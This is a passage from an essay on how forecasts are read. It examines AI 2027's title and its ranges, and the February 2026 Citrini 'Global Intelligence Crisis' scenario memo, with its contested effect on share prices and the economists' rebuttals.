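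The finding about bare forecasts is more likely to carry over. If half of the public sees little uncertainty in a line on a chart, probably at least as many will see little in a year used as a title, which looks even more definite. A missed AI forecast is also likely to be of the damaging kind. If nothing dramatic happens in 2027, people who were already sceptical will take that as evidence for their view, much as an unlucky miss moves inflation away from the forecast.

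Readers anchor on ranges too, but a range can still show how sure the author is, and the author can point to it after a missed prediction. A range can also be too wide to be much use. Lifland's 80% range for an automated coder covers 43 years, and a government couldn't plan much with that alone. It would also need to know that he thought there was an even chance of one by January 2030.

A range has to be where readers will see it. AI 2027 had ranges from the start, some reaching past 2050, but they were in separate documents, and newspapers based their coverage on the title. A fan chart avoids this problem because readers see the band along with the line. A title is too short for a range, so the range could go in a subtitle. Based on Kokotajlo's forecast in April 2025, the subtitle could have read, "The most likely year for AGI, with a 60% chance that it comes later."

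The headline of the November 2026 update has the same weakness. It says the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All", softened only by "Looks Like", while the text makes the forecast conditional on no deliberate slowdown and calls on companies to pause. If they paused and 2027 passed without an explosion, the forecast would not have failed, but people who remembered only the headline would think it had.

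## The Citrini scenario: fiction with figures, and a fall in share prices

Readers of AI 2027 could find its authors' probabilities by looking beyond the title. Ten months later, Citrini, a small investment research firm, published a scenario full of exact figures but with no probabilities, and share prices fell the next day.

### A memo from June 2028

James van Geelen founded Citrini Research in 2023 to study how trends such as weight-loss drugs and AI affect share prices. On Sunday 22 February 2026, he and Alap Shah published Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the preface, they call it "a scenario, not a prediction".

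In the memo, American unemployment has just reached 10.2%, 0.3 points more than investors expected. (The real figure was 4.3% in January 2026.) The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 high. The cause is a loop in which, as AI improves, companies lay off office workers and spend the savings on more AI. The workers then spend less, so companies sell less and protect their profits by buying still more AI. AI agents also shop around for consumers and ruin businesses such as DoorDash, which profit from people who can't be bothered to compare prices. Software companies default on loans that life insurers have helped to fund, and by 2028 lenders doubt that borrowers who have lost high salaries will repay their mortgages.

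The scenario tells much of this through invented headlines, dated and credited to real news organisations. One, from September 2027, reports that the software company Zendesk has broken the terms of a $5 billion loan, which its lenders now value at 58 cents on the dollar.

The memo includes no estimate of how likely its events are. The closest it comes is a remark near the end that some of these scenarios certainly won't happen. The 10.2% is an unemployment rate, not the chance of a crisis, so if the memo made a crisis seem more likely, the chain of causes was probably the main reason, as in the example of the invasion of Poland.

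Van Geelen gave a probability only after prices had fallen, so nobody trading on Monday had seen it. He put the scenario's probability at 10–15%, according to Spoken Goods' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), a summary of his interview on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast. Another summary, also titled *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), adds that he regretted naming individual companies.

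### A Monday with several explanations

The social media post that launched the memo drew 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1%, from 6,909.51 to 6,837.75. The Nasdaq Composite, which contains many technology companies, fell 1.1%, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which covers 30 large companies, fell 1.7%.

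Journalists disagreed about how much of the fall the memo caused. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) said the memo and tariffs had both dragged down the Dow. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip caused partly by "a self-published work of fiction". Rennison (2026), in *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street*, called the memo one factor in a modest decline. Choe's Associated Press report, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026), did not mention Citrini.

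There was plenty of other news. The table combines Choe's report with City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* and TheStreet Pro's *More Than Citrini, Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now*.

| News | Share prices |
|---|---|
| On Saturday President Trump raised his new worldwide tariffs from 10% to 15% | Shares fell generally on Monday |
| On Friday Anthropic announced an AI tool that finds security flaws in software | CrowdStrike, a security company, fell 8% on Friday and 9.8% on Monday |
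| On Monday Anthropic announced an AI tool for COBOL, an old programming language that banks still use | IBM fell 13.2%, its worst day since 2000 |
| Snow and high winds cancelled thousands of flights | United Airlines fell 5.2% |
| A Novo Nordisk weight-loss drug did worse in a trial than a similar drug from Eli Lilly | Novo Nordisk fell 16.4% and Eli Lilly rose 4.9% |

CrowdStrike's shares began falling two days before the memo came out. IBM's drop helps explain why the Dow fell further than the other indexes, because IBM is one of the Dow's 30 companies and the Dow gives more weight to higher-priced shares.

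The best evidence that the memo had an effect is that shares in companies it named fell. The Edge Singapore reported that DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone fell by at least 6%, and that Uber, Mastercard, Visa, Capital One and Apollo fell by 4% or more. American Express was the only card company in the first group, and the memo had described it as the hardest hit of the card companies, which is a small sign that traders were working from the text. But American Express has many well-paid customers, so anybody worried about office jobs might have sold it first.

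In an event study, economists estimate how much a share would normally have moved, given the whole market's movement that day, and attribute the rest to news about the company. Nobody appears to have published one for this Monday. Such a study would be difficult, because Citrini chose companies it thought AI threatened, and their shares could have fallen after Anthropic's announcements without the memo. A fair test would compare each named company with an equally exposed rival that Citrini left out. The timing of the price changes would also help. Choe reports that shares were briefly higher during the morning, although traders had been able to read the memo since Sunday.

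### What a 1% fall could mean

Suppose that the whole fall was due to the memo. The simplest way to turn it into a change of belief is to assume two outcomes: either the crisis happens and shares lose a known fraction of their value, or it doesn't and they keep their present value. If traders price the index at the average of the two, weighted by their credence in each, then

rise in credence = fall in price ÷ loss in the crisis

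If the scenario would cut share prices by 38%, a 1% fall today would require investors to raise the probability they give it by 1/38, or about 2.6 percentage points. But Citrini measured its 38% from an imaginary peak of nearly 8,000 in October 2026. A 38% fall from 8,000 leaves the index at 4,960, which is only 28% below its actual level on the Friday before the memo. With a 28% loss, a 1% fall would require the probability to rise by about 3.5 points.

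So a fall that made headlines around the world could have come from traders raising their estimate of the chance of a crisis from 2% to 5.5%. If they had gone from ruling a crisis out to accepting van Geelen's 10–15%, the same model would give a fall of 2.8% to 4.2%.

Even 3.5 points is probably too high. If the tariffs and Anthropic's tools caused half of the fall, the memo accounts for a rise of about 1.8 points. This holds only if the other news was bad on balance, since good news would have hidden some of the memo's effect. Eli Lilly, one of the largest companies in the index, rose, but most of the day's other news was bad. The model also assumes that investors treat a loss in a crisis like any other loss. Many would mind it more, because their jobs and homes would be at risk at the same time. If they counted each dollar lost in the crisis as two, a rise of 1.8 points would explain the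 entire fall.

The estimate depends on which bad outcome traders had in mind. If the memo made them worry about a milder slump that would cut the index by 10%, a 1% fall would require them to raise their probability of that slump by ten percentage points.

A greater belief in the crisis cannot fully explain DoorDash's 6% fall. Even if the crisis would make DoorDash worthless, traders' probability for it would have had to rise by six points, well above the 3.5 consistent with the index. One explanation is that traders accepted part of the argument. Even without mass unemployment, AI agents could compare delivery apps, and new rivals could pass nearly all of the delivery fee to drivers. This is more probable than the whole story by the conjunction rule. A trader who had not thought of it before had a good reason to value the company less.

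Share prices could also have fallen without anyone changing their beliefs about AI. A trader might think the crisis has no chance of happening but know that millions of people have seen the memo. She expects some of them to sell DoorDash on Monday and the price to recover later in the week, so she sells early and plans to buy back. If enough traders think like her, the price falls even though none of them believes the memo, and the fall seems to confirm that others do.

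The recovery that followed is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. The S&P 500 rose 0.8% on Tuesday, recovering about three-quarters of its loss, and Rennison reports that Expedia regained 5% after falling 7%. But prices also recover when traders hear reassuring news, and that Tuesday a Federal Reserve governor publicly dismissed the idea of mass unemployment.

Anyone who took the memo literally had a reason to hold the S&P 500 for a while. In the story, the index climbs 16% from its real level in February to its October peak, and chipmakers thrive even after the economy weakens. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 8/24/2026* (2026) put the index at 7,652.86, 12% above its close on the day of the fall. Citrini and its critics could both have expected that rise, so it isn't evidence against the scenario.

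A betting market on the scenario would measure belief more directly than share prices do. According to Spoken Goods, someone opened one after the memo spread. Its price would still reflect what traders expected other traders to do, and there is no price from before the memo to compare it with.

### What the critics disputed

The most detailed rebuttal came from Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the firm's strategist Frank Flight argued that higher productivity lowers prices, which leaves consumers with more to spend. He added that the owners of AI companies also spend, invest or pay tax on their profits. Demand would therefore collapse, he argued, only if wages collapsed and the owners' money stopped circulating altogether.

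The economist Paul Krugman makes a similar argument in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, but allows one exception. AI could cause a recession if the people and companies it hurt were deep in debt and had to cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs. Krugman sees no evidence of that. Citrini's story relies on this exception, through software companies' loans and $13 trillion of mortgages, so the argument depends largely on how much debt the losers would have. The memo's defaults are invented, so they don't settle that question.

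Critics also doubted the scenario's speed. Flight pointed out that advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and that rapid automation would push up the price of computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks. Van Geelen replied in his interview that the new jobs were mostly for AI engineers, which he saw as a sign of replacement. Anil Kashyap, an economist quoted in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, thought that large organisations could not change nearly as fast as the scenario requires.

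History offers some support to each side. Flight cited the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that rising productivity would lead to a 15-hour working week. Productivity rose, but people wanted more things and kept working. The tech analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed instead to what economists call Engels' pause, a period around 1800 when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. A repeat of that pause would be slower and less dramatic than Citrini's scenario, and would not require a financial crash.

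Many of the critics did not contradict van Geelen's estimate, since someone who gives the crisis a 10–15% chance also thinks it probably won't happen. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, wrote that the most likely answer to whether AI would be radically different from earlier shocks was "No, not fundamentally." A critic who put the chance at 1% would have disagreed with van Geelen, but the memo gave no number to dispute. Flight instead mocked the idea that job losses could be "inferred with significant certainty from a hypothetical scenario", which the authors had not claimed. Lichtenberg, too, wrote of what Citrini "predicts", although the first sentence of his article calls the essay fiction.

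The Kent Clark Center asked its panel of finance experts whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services within five years would substantially reduce the share prices of companies with many white-collar employees. With answers weighted by confidence, 61% of the experts were uncertain, 10% agreed, and 29% disagreed or strongly disagreed. The answers are about what would follow from a boom, so they don't show how likely the experts thought Citrini's crisis was.

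### Martians and investors

Krugman compares the memo with Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which CBS broadcast in October 1938 as news reports of a Martian invasion. Announcers said from time to time that it was a drama, but Krugman writes that thousands of Americans panicked. He thinks they were ready to panic because the economy had just relapsed and war was approaching in Europe. Investors in February 2026 were likewise nervous about tariffs and a possible American attack on Iran, so an essay with no new facts could rattle them.

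Van Geelen gave much the same explanation. According to Fahrutdinov's *"Alchemist" who earned 200%*, he told Bloomberg that investors were already worried about AI's effect on existing companies. The fall surprised him, and he said he would not have made the memo free if he had expected it. He had not bet against ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express, all of which the memo named. His model portfolio included Nvidia and Alphabet, which is consistent with his view that the crisis had at most a 15% chance.

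The comparison with 1938 fits the traders' mood better than their beliefs. Listeners who panicked in 1938 thought that the invasion was happening, so an announcement that it was fiction could have corrected them. Nobody trading on Monday thought it was June 2028. According to the preface, the scenario wasn't a prediction, but readers could still find the crisis likely. Labelling a story as fiction likewise does little to stop readers from learning about the world from it.

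Media historians have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic of 1938. The evidence about the Citrini memo has a similar weakness, because most of it is journalists' explanations of a fall in prices, written that day or soon afterwards. Krugman wrote only that the memo "may have played a role".
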